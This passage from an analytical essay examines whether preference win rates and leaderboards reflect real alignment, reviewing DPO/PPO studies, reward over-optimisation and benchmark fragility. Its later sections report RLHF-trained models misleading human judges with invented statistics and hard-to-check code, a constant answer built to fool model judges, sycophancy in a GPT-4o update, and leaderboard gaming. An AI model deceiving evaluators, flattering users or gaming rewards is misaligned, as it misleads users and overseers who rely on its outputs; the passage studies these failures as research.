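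Yang and colleagues' comparison helps explain the gap between PPO and DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and had a version of GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline on AlpacaEval. The model won 18.2% of comparisons when trained with ordinary DPO, which learns from stored answers, and 45.3% when trained with PPO. It won 43.8% with online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training, and a reward model, which ordinary DPO doesn't need, ranks them before DPO's formula is applied. So most of PPO's advantage in this test disappeared once DPO also learned from new answers.

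The remaining difference of 1.6 points is too small to interpret. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if they count as independent trials, a win rate near one half is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two methods on the same prompts is a little more precise, but many of the gains that papers report for new variants are this small.

We can also use Yang and colleagues' results to check whether a ranking of methods carries over from one base model to another, as Hardt found for image classifiers. Their results cover fourteen entries, including the model before preference training and their own method. The rank correlation between the AlpacaEval win rates for the Llama model and those for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. On Arena-Hard it is only 0.62. One variant, IPO, did worse than DPO on both tests with Llama and better on both with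 Qwen. A reader could safely conclude that learning from fresh answers usually helped, but not that one formula for learning from stored answers was better than another.

The benchmarks sometimes differed even on whether training helped. With Qwen, all twelve existing methods raised the AlpacaEval win rate, but ten of them lowered the model's average MT-Bench score by a small amount, at most a third of a point out of ten. Yang and colleagues say their method consistently outperforms the others, but plain DPO scored higher on MT-Bench in this setting, 7.83 against 7.78. Their comparison is broad but not independent, since researchers who propose a method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals.

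### Data, tuning and the choice of formula

Training on fresh answers from the model itself does not help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models with DPO, either on a fixed collection of other models' answers or on the model's own. The same automatic preference model labelled both kinds of data, so that any difference in results would come from the answers rather than the labelling. The table shows the change in length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate after one round of training.

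| Starting model | Stored answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | +3.1 points | +9.5 points |
| Zephyr, 7 billion, before preference training | +12.7 points | +5.6 points |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | +0.2 points | −1.6 points |

A team that had tested only Llama 3 would have recommended the model's own answers, and a team that had tested only Zephyr would have recommended stored ones, each based on a sound experiment with a clear result. For Zephyr, the better choice changed after a first round on stored answers. A second such round added 3.0 points, while a round on the model's own answers added 12.5.

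Win rates also depend on the prompts. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, rewrote unclear instructions in a popular dataset before generating answers to them. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 11.9% to 18.8%. Switching from DPO to SimPO with the original instructions raised it only to 15.9%. This is consistent with Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that data matter more than the algorithm. With a Mistral model, however, SimPO added more (3.9 points) than better instructions did (1.7 points).

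SimPO's success with Mistral also depended on the benchmark. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval, but on MT-Bench it won 24% of comparisons with the baseline, while DPO won 36%. On a third benchmark, Evol-Instruct, training with SimPO lowered the model's win rate from 16.3% to 12.4% but raised its average score from 4.87 to 5.56.

Lee and colleagues ran the Llama comparison a second time, using a different model to rewrite the instructions. This change should not have affected training on the original instructions, and the starting model's scores are identical in both sets of results. Yet DPO on the original instructions now scored 17.6% instead of 11.9%, and SimPO scored 14.9% instead of 15.9%. SimPO's four-point lead became a lead of nearly three points for DPO. Since the ranking can flip within a single paper, a lead of this size between two papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

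Zhang and Ranganath have an explanation for results like these. They trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, in 72 ways, combining three versions of the win-rate objective, four penalty strengths, three ways of estimating preferences and two datasets. They also trained a judge and used it both to relabel all the data and to score the results, so, unusually, they knew exactly which preferences the model was supposed to learn.

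Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no version of the objective did best in every setting. The best predictor of a run's win rate was how well the optimisation had gone, measured by how far training had reduced the loss. A correlation that strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. None of the choices about what to optimise had a statistically significant effect. Most surprisingly, the standard RLHF objective produced a lower win rate in all eight matched settings when it used the true preferences instead of a reward model's estimate of them.

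Perfect information about preferences should not make a model worse at satisfying them, so these runs probably optimised badly, although Zhang and Ranganath did not establish why. If the same holds for larger models, a gain credited to a better objective may only reflect a luckier or better-tuned run. Zhang and Ranganath suggest repeating such training from several random starting points, which would show how much of a reported gain is luck.

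### One benchmark name, several measures

In principle, ratings let readers compare win rates across papers without repeating the experiments. A model rated 1,100 should win 64% of comparisons with a baseline rated 1,000 and about 30% with a baseline rated 1,250. The same model could therefore win 64% in one paper and 30% in another, and a reader might think the first result came from a much stronger model. A reader who knows both baselines' ratings can correct for this, but only if the same kind of rater made all the judgements.

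Papers that report results on AlpacaEval 2 often change both the baseline and the judge. According to Liu and colleagues, the default for both is a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. The table shows what three later papers used, and the uncorrected win rate each reports for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with DPO. Haldar and colleagues' figure is for a form of DPO that learns from ranked lists.

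| Paper | Judge | Baseline | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4, November 2023 | 5.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 18.2% |
| Haldar and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | The same Llama before training | 48.6% |

These figures can't be compared directly. The first two baselines are about equally strong, since Liu and colleagues found that the GPT-4o of May 2024 won 45.5% of comparisons with the older GPT-4. So most of the threefold difference between 5.9% and 18.2% must come from the judge, the version of Llama or the training, and the papers don't provide a way to separate their effects.

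In the third paper, Haldar and colleagues compared each trained model with its own earlier version. This is a sensible way to measure what training added, but it makes the numbers look impressive. Their best method won 94.8% of comparisons when applied to a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 55.3% when applied to an 8-billion-parameter one. On the Elo scale, the smaller model gained about 506 points and the larger one about 37. The smaller model's larger gain may mostly reflect how poorly it followed instructions beforehand, and doesn't mean that it ended up better than the larger model.

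Even within one paper, a method can succeed on one version of the score and fail on another. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 on stored answers, the model's own answers became about a sixth shorter. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 24.6% to 27.7%, while its uncorrected win rate fell from 24.5% to 22.9%.

Arena-Hard has the same problem. Liu and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as their main baseline, while Yang and colleagues used the November version. Liu and colleagues also scored 23 models on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts in three ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first on the ordinary score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first after a correction for style, and an earlier version of GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o was the judge. Three companies could therefore each truthfully say that their model came first on Arena-Hard.

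The judges were also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict changed with the order in 58% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 51% on Arena-Hard. They did not let it declare a draw, so the answers in many of these pairs may have been about equally good. Counting both orders makes such a pair a draw, which is fair, but leaves fewer than half the comparisons to decide the ranking.

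Win rates within a paper can still be compared if the team holds the judge, the baseline and the prompts fixed. But much of the appeal of a common score was that results from separate groups would be comparable too. For that, researchers would need to publish their models' answers, so that others could have a new judge compare them, or at least report win rates on the benchmark's default version alongside those from their own version.

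### Automatic benchmarks and Arena's ranking

Developers of automatic benchmarks usually justified them by their agreement with Arena's rankings, which are based on human votes. Liu and colleagues rechecked this agreement using 23 models and Arena's April 2025 ranking. The table gives the benchmarks' rank correlations with Arena's ordinary ranking and with its style-corrected ranking.

| Benchmark | Arena, style-corrected | Arena, ordinary |
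|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 0.746 | 0.815 |

Liu and colleagues report that all the alignment benchmarks agreed less with Arena than they had at release, and that agreement had fallen most for AlpacaEval and MixEval. The paper also reports a much higher agreement figure for AlpacaEval, 0.925, but only after averaging its ranking with IFEval's. On its own, AlpacaEval ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash first, although Arena's voters ranked it 41st. It also ranked the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 below the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, although they were 22nd and 74th on Arena, respectively.

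With only 23 models, these correlations are imprecise. The data are compatible with a correlation of anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9 for AlpacaEval. The models and Arena's ranking had also changed since the benchmarks appeared, so this was not a repeat of the original checks. Liu and colleagues think the likely cause is that they tested stronger models, which are harder to rank. If they are right, a benchmark that worked well when its designers checked it will become less reliable as models improve, and nobody will notice unless someone repeats the check. Agreement with human voters may have been a good reason to choose AlpacaEval in 2024, but a paper that gives this reason in 2026 needs new evidence for it.

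IFEval, in the top row of the table, uses simple programs instead of a judge to check whether a model obeyed instructions about things like format. Yet it matched the style-corrected Arena ranking slightly better than Arena-Hard did. A benchmark can agree closely with Arena without measuring what voters like because, over such a wide range of models, the more capable ones tend to do better at almost everything. High agreement with Arena shows that a test can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is poor evidence that the test can tell which of two similar models trained in different ways is better, which is what researchers on preference training most need.

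### How two votes can change the leader

A few votes can decide which model comes first in Arena's own ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of the ranking. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to put a different model first.

When two models have nearly equal ratings, even a very small change in the data can reverse their order. Suppose models A and B meet 1,001 times and A wins 501 of these comparisons. If we delete two of A's wins, B leads by 500 to 499. Actual ratings also depend on votes against other models, so a surprising loss to a weak opponent lowers a model's rating too, but the same principle applies.

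Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for the most damaging votes. Two votes picked at random would probably have involved other models and left the order unchanged. The result also doesn't show that large gaps are fragile. If A had won 640 of 1,000 comparisons, a lead of about 100 points, someone would have to delete 281 of its wins to put B ahead. The finding therefore undermines claims about which of two nearly equal models is better, but not a claim such as "this year's model is much preferred to last year's".

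Arena's published method already accounts for much of this sensitivity to a few votes, because it lets models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Two models that trade places when two votes are removed would almost certainly have overlapping intervals. The problem arises when companies and journalists report first place as a clear win.

Huang and colleagues found the rankings from MT-Bench notably more robust, and suggest that this is because of its expert raters and carefully written questions. Wider gaps between the models would also make the rankings more robust, so this is not yet a reason to prefer experts. Neither rankings based on model judges nor those based on people were consistently more sensitive to deleting a few votes. None of these checks can detect a bias that most raters share. If nearly every voter favours confident answers, the ranking will look robust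 despite that bias, because deleting a few votes won't change it.

### What later researchers could reuse

The strongest case for accumulation is the tools. DPO became a component that other researchers could adopt, alter or combine with other methods, and public code libraries let them do so without rebuilding it. Lee and colleagues, for example, ran both DPO and SimPO with one such library. Part of DPO's value also doesn't depend on win rates, because it works without a separate reward model and needs less computing. Such advantages are easier to verify than a two-point gain in win rate. Yang and colleagues report a similar advantage for their own method, which they say took 53% less time than online DPO and 80% less than PPO.

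Data accumulated too, though less straightforwardly. The papers by Yang, Lee, Sun and Haldar and their colleagues all drew on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with answers from several models and preferences from GPT-4. Yang and colleagues used these preferences. Sun and colleagues kept the answers but had another model label them again. Lee and colleagues, and Haldar and colleagues, generated new answers and used two further reward models to rank them. The four teams therefore appear to share a dataset but trained their models toward four different sets of preferences. Reusing the prompts saved work, but a difference between their results could come from the labels as easily as from the method.

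The reuse also spread the dataset's faults. Lee and colleagues found that many of its instructions were ambiguous or incomplete, and that the best of several answers to a poor instruction tended to score lower than the best answers to a good one. Earlier studies had treated the instructions as fixed and tried to improve the answers or the labels. Lee and colleagues found and repaired a problem in the dataset they had inherited, which is ordinary, useful cumulative work.

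Specific recipes have held up less well. "Use PPO, not DPO", "use the model's own answers" and "use SimPO" were each good advice for some combination of model, data and benchmark but poor for another. More general advice has held up best: improving the data, tuning the rival method as carefully as one's own, and choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate, because DPO's training loss can be misleading.

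There has been more progress on explanations than the unstable rankings suggest. One example concerns the simplest way to learn from preferences, which is to train a model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. If both answers in each pair came from the starting model, Zhang and Ranganath prove that the ideal result of this training beats the starting model at a rate of

$$0.5 + 2 \times \text{average variance of } q$$

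where $q$ is an answer's chance of beating another answer that the same model gives to the same prompt. The variance measures how much $q$ differs from one answer to the next. If raters like all the model's answers equally, the variance is zero and training gains nothing. If raters can put all the answers in a strict order, $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is one twelfth, and the win rate is two thirds. That is the most this method can achieve in one round. The formula tells a researcher to collect more varied answers before collecting more votes, and in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, models trained this way did about as well as it predicted.

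Sun and colleagues' explanation for their conflicting results is more tentative. They propose that a model first needs varied examples to learn what raters like, and later needs good examples close to its own best answers. On this view, the results for Zephyr and Llama 3 differed because the models were at different stages. Sun and colleagues also offer a test for which stage a model has reached. A preference model compares the model's own answers with the stored ones on 2,000 prompts, which takes about 3% of the computation needed for one pass through the training data. They report that the idea held for two further models and for a second training method. In Lakatos's terms, the test counts in the proposal's favour because it lets researchers predict which data will work better, rather than only explain results already known.

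The test's scope is narrow, as its developers acknowledge. It relies on a chosen preference model, and if that model is weak or biased, the test will still find the best data for satisfying it. Zhang and Ranganath's formula also takes the rater's preferences as given. Both explanations add to what researchers know about training a model to satisfy any rater, regardless of what that rater overlooks.

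## Whether a higher win rate meant a better-aligned model

To test whether raters prefer the right things, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from those raters, because more votes can't show this. An easier substitute is a simulated rater whose preferences researchers can look up exactly.

### Over-optimisation in a simulation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, copied InstructGPT's set-up but replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for high proxy scores and measured how the gold score changed.

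The simplest way to push is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves the answers from what the starting model would usually write, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability after optimisation. To calculate the divergence, we sample many answers from the optimised model, divide each answer's new probability by its original one, take the logarithm, and average the results. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it depends only on $n$ and equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

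If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ is how fast quality improves at first and $b$ is how fast the damage builds up. The table uses the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
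| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Quality peaks at $d = a/2b = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 answers. Keeping the best of 10,000 gives a slightly worse answer than keeping the best of 10, even though its proxy score is higher. At about 24 million answers, the whole gain would be gone. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, $d\,(a - b \ln d)$.

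Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because they would shrink the gain without reversing it.

Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers add to RLHF as a safeguard, acted like stopping the training early and did not give better answers at the same distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

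These curves support Leike's claim that researchers can optimise a metric for a while before they need a better one. But the gold model was trained on labellers' comparisons, so the experiment measures how far a proxy diverges from a simulated rater and leaves open whether raters' judgments are correct. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They also note that the simulation's results may not carry over to people, because two reward models may share errors that a person would not make.

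Developers can detect the kind of over-optimisation in this experiment by asking raters again, since a falling gold score means that the simulated rater likes the answers less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies this approach to methods like DPO, using GPT-4's win rates instead of the gold score. These methods also led to over-optimisation, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. A win rate from a separate judge can therefore show that training has gone too far. Correcting for length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

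Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how quality depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived one from a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The rule predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this curve explained 99% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well, but the square-root curve fitted the larger proxies better when the labels had no noise.

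Under this rule, if going from a thousand comparisons to a million brings a certain gain, getting the same gain again would require going from a million to about eleven billion. The theory also implies that developers should let a model stray further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### When people accept wrong answers

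Asking raters again does not help if training has made the model's mistakes harder for people to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model with seven billion parameters received a long passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, another model of that size wrote solutions to difficult problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

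Wen and colleagues then trained both models with RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on Arena's public votes and one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the team instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

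The team hired 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. For each task, the judges saw answers given before and after training to 250 questions, and did not know which were which. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
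|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. In the middle row, people did worse than chance.

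Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The result also didn't come from a few gullible judges. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

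On a reading question about moving research funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented statistics. A judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program written after training passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but was much easier to recognise as wrong.

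The reading task was very hard to judge because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and nobody could read one properly in three minutes. Raters who compare recipes or short emails can check much more of what they see. The judges also assessed one answer at a time, whereas a win rate comes from comparisons, and a competing answer might have exposed some of the errors. But the experiment closely matches the critics' argument in another respect, because training with a reward model that had learned from Arena's votes made a model more convincing without making it noticeably more accurate.

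Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this kind of detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. Leike had proposed planting flaws to see whether raters could find them. The detector's failure suggests that success at finding planted flaws may be a poor guide to finding those that training produces unintentionally.

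Model judges can fail even more badly. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after length correction, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench. Its developers designed the answer to fool the judges, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models earned their scores this way. But it shows that a high score from a model judge doesn't guarantee even a relevant answer, so somebody has to look at the answers too.

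### Preference scores and general ability

Many win rates compare models that differ in size and training data as well as in alignment training. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how closely preference scores follow general ability across such models.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on a common scale. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varied most from model to model. It captured 70.8% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score.

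The capability score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Arena. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues conclude that preference scores largely measure capability, and that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one. They call this "safetywashing".

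However, a test that correlates highly with capability may also measure something else. Suppose a test score is 0.79 times a model's capability plus 0.62 times an unrelated quality, such as willingness to admit ignorance, with both in standard deviations. The score will correlate with capability at 0.79, but a developer who improves only the unrelated quality by one standard deviation would raise the score by 0.62. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the rest of the score reflects honesty, good manners, long answers or noise.

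The models in the sample also ranged in size from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that, so differences in capability would explain most of the variation in scores on almost any test. Capability matters much less when a developer compares two versions of one model.

Ren and colleagues report that the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy across language models. Yet they accept that it may isolate calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, when used to compare techniques on a single model. A win rate might likewise be a poor measure of alignment across different companies' models but useful for comparing training methods on the same base model.

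When models are equally capable, whether a win rate is useful depends on what raters respond to. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. Ren and colleagues' strong correlations could still be right if preference scores separate more capable models from less capable ones but not good alignment training from bad. A direct test of this explanation would compare many versions of the same base model.

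Another result from Ren and colleagues is more worrying for defenders. They scored models on sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to favour, with higher scores meaning less sycophancy. The scores had a −0.67 correlation with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

If both correlations come from the same models, the correlation between MT-Bench and the sycophancy score must also be negative, between −0.07 and −0.98. Models that did better on MT-Bench would then have tended to flatter more, though the link could be very weak. Arena correlates less with capability, so its correlation with the sycophancy score could be positive or negative. This doesn't show that preference training caused the sycophancy, because base models, which had no chat training, showed almost the same trend.

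### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also compare preference results with what happens after a release. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

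OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's earlier statement that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

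Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. In such trials the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

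This case supports the critics' argument about raters. Users preferred the update in a real trial, but within days the company decided the update was not what it wanted. The case also shows why a single comparison may miss sycophancy. An answer that supports a user's plan to quit a job may be pleasant to read and seem reasonable by itself, but the harm may appear only when the model encourages one bad idea after another.

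The evidence about cause is weaker. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and did not publish a version of the update without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. Memory of earlier conversations may have worsened the problem in some cases. The main reward signal had also been limiting sycophancy, so the problem was partly how OpenAI combined its signals. A defender could add that the company found the fault and reversed the update in less than a week, partly by listening to users, which is the sort of learning from experience that Leike recommended.

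Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let evidence of bad behaviour block a launch even when users prefer the new model in trials.

### Correcting for length and style

Researchers who maintain preference metrics knew about some of these biases early. AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length because human raters also tended to prefer longer answers. Once other teams began competing on the leaderboard, it became clear that a model could exploit the automated judge's bias toward length much more than that of human raters.

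Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\gamma_x\big)$$

As in DPO's formula, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model's general advantage over the baseline is $\theta$. In the length term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting these terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

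Suppose a model has no real advantage over the baseline, so the other two terms are zero, but each of its answers is one standard deviation longer and $\phi$ is 1. The judge will prefer it 68% of the time, because $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76 and $\sigma(0.76)$ is 0.68. Setting the length term to zero gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be either brief or as detailed as possible. Depending on the request, GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from writing longer answers.

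The team also tried to cheat the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute their losses to length. This raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small adjustment to the regression reduced it to 12.2%, still above the original rate.

Arena's operators did something similar with human votes. They were responding to a surprising ranking in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did very well and Anthropic's Claude did worse than its reputation. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and adds that Claude refused slightly too many requests. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which estimates the effect of length and formatting on votes together with the models' ratings, then leaves the style effect out of the published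 rating. LMSYS reported that style had a strong effect and that the ranking changed.

Neither correction shows whether a feature of style is also a sign of quality. An answer may be longer because it includes a useful warning, and raters may prefer it for the warning. If a model's longer answers usually contain more of value, the regression will count part of that value as length bias. Style control also does not adjust for refusals, which may be sensible or annoying depending on the request.

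LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method, proposing that cheerful language and emojis might influence votes as much as layout does and adding both to the regression. LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

### Whether the corrections predicted anything new

By Lakatos's standard, these repairs count as progress only if they led researchers to predict something new that turned out to be true. For AlpacaEval, the best candidate for such a prediction is closer agreement with human voters on Arena. Dubois and colleagues fitted their regression to a model judge's verdicts, not to Arena's votes, yet the correction raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, as one would hope if length bias had been distorting the ranking. But they also used agreement with Arena to choose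 among several corrections, so it was not an independent test. The improvement could also be due to chance, since the $p$-value was 0.07.

The benchmark correlations from Liu and colleagues in the previous section are less encouraging. Length-corrected AlpacaEval correlated less strongly with Arena's style-corrected ranking than with the ordinary one, although both corrections are supposed to remove the effect of length. IFEval, which does not use a judge, correlated slightly better with the style-corrected ranking, as expected if style control removes something irrelevant from the votes. With so few models, either difference could be due to chance.

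The sentiment correction did begin as a prediction. Arena's team had found that layout influenced votes and proposed that emotional tone would too. But the prediction was about what sways voters, not about the hard core that the corrections are meant to protect, which is that pleasing voters makes a model better aligned. If researchers add a new correction every time they discover another way to please voters, they may preserve the metric each time without being able to predict the next discovery. The constant answer won 86.5% of comparisons after the length correction because it exploited something other than length. Correcting for length or emojis would not have reliably revealed the problem with GPT-4o either, because a model can endorse a bad idea in one plain sentence.

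Research on over-optimisation has a much better record of prediction, and Lakatos would call it progressive. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-$n$ sampling from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then tested it with up to 60,000 and called this "a true advance prediction". Their formula for reinforcement learning later fitted DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues derived their rule about the amount of data before they fitted it.

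However, this is progress in understanding how a proxy fails, and every test used another model's scores or preferences as the standard of quality. A defender can fairly count it as knowledge about alignment, because developers who train on preferences need to know when to stop. To support the hard core itself, researchers would have to use preference scores to correctly predict which of two models will be more honest on questions that raters can't check.

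## Whether the metric drew effort away from other problems

Win rates redirected research only if people, money or computing time that went into raising preference scores would otherwise have gone into something else. The amount of preference research can't establish this by itself, because without the metric the same people might have done the same work, or might never have worked on alignment at all. Better evidence would show that effort moved after a preference metric became important, that it moved most where the metric mattered most, and that other projects shrank as a result.

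Win rates could have drawn effort away from other problems at AI companies and among alignment researchers, but evidence about one group may not apply to the other. The evidence about the companies is detailed because Arena's records show which models they entered.

### Private testing and Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million Arena battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names. To identify the developers, the researchers collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. By this rough method they identified 27 versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. A developer could release whichever version did best, and Arena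 did not publish the ratings of the others.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models less often than competing models.

Meta's twenty-seven versions may not have required much more work. A developer usually finishes training with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and has to choose one. If Meta already had most of these versions, testing them on Arena took little extra effort. The rankings of November 2024 suggest that some developers were paying closer attention to the leaderboard. A Google model took first place on 14 November, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly lead twice in one week unless it was testing several versions at once.

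Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of a developer optimizing for the metric. In April 2025 Arena's users learned that the version Meta had entered was not the one it had released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a statement in which Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and changed their rules.

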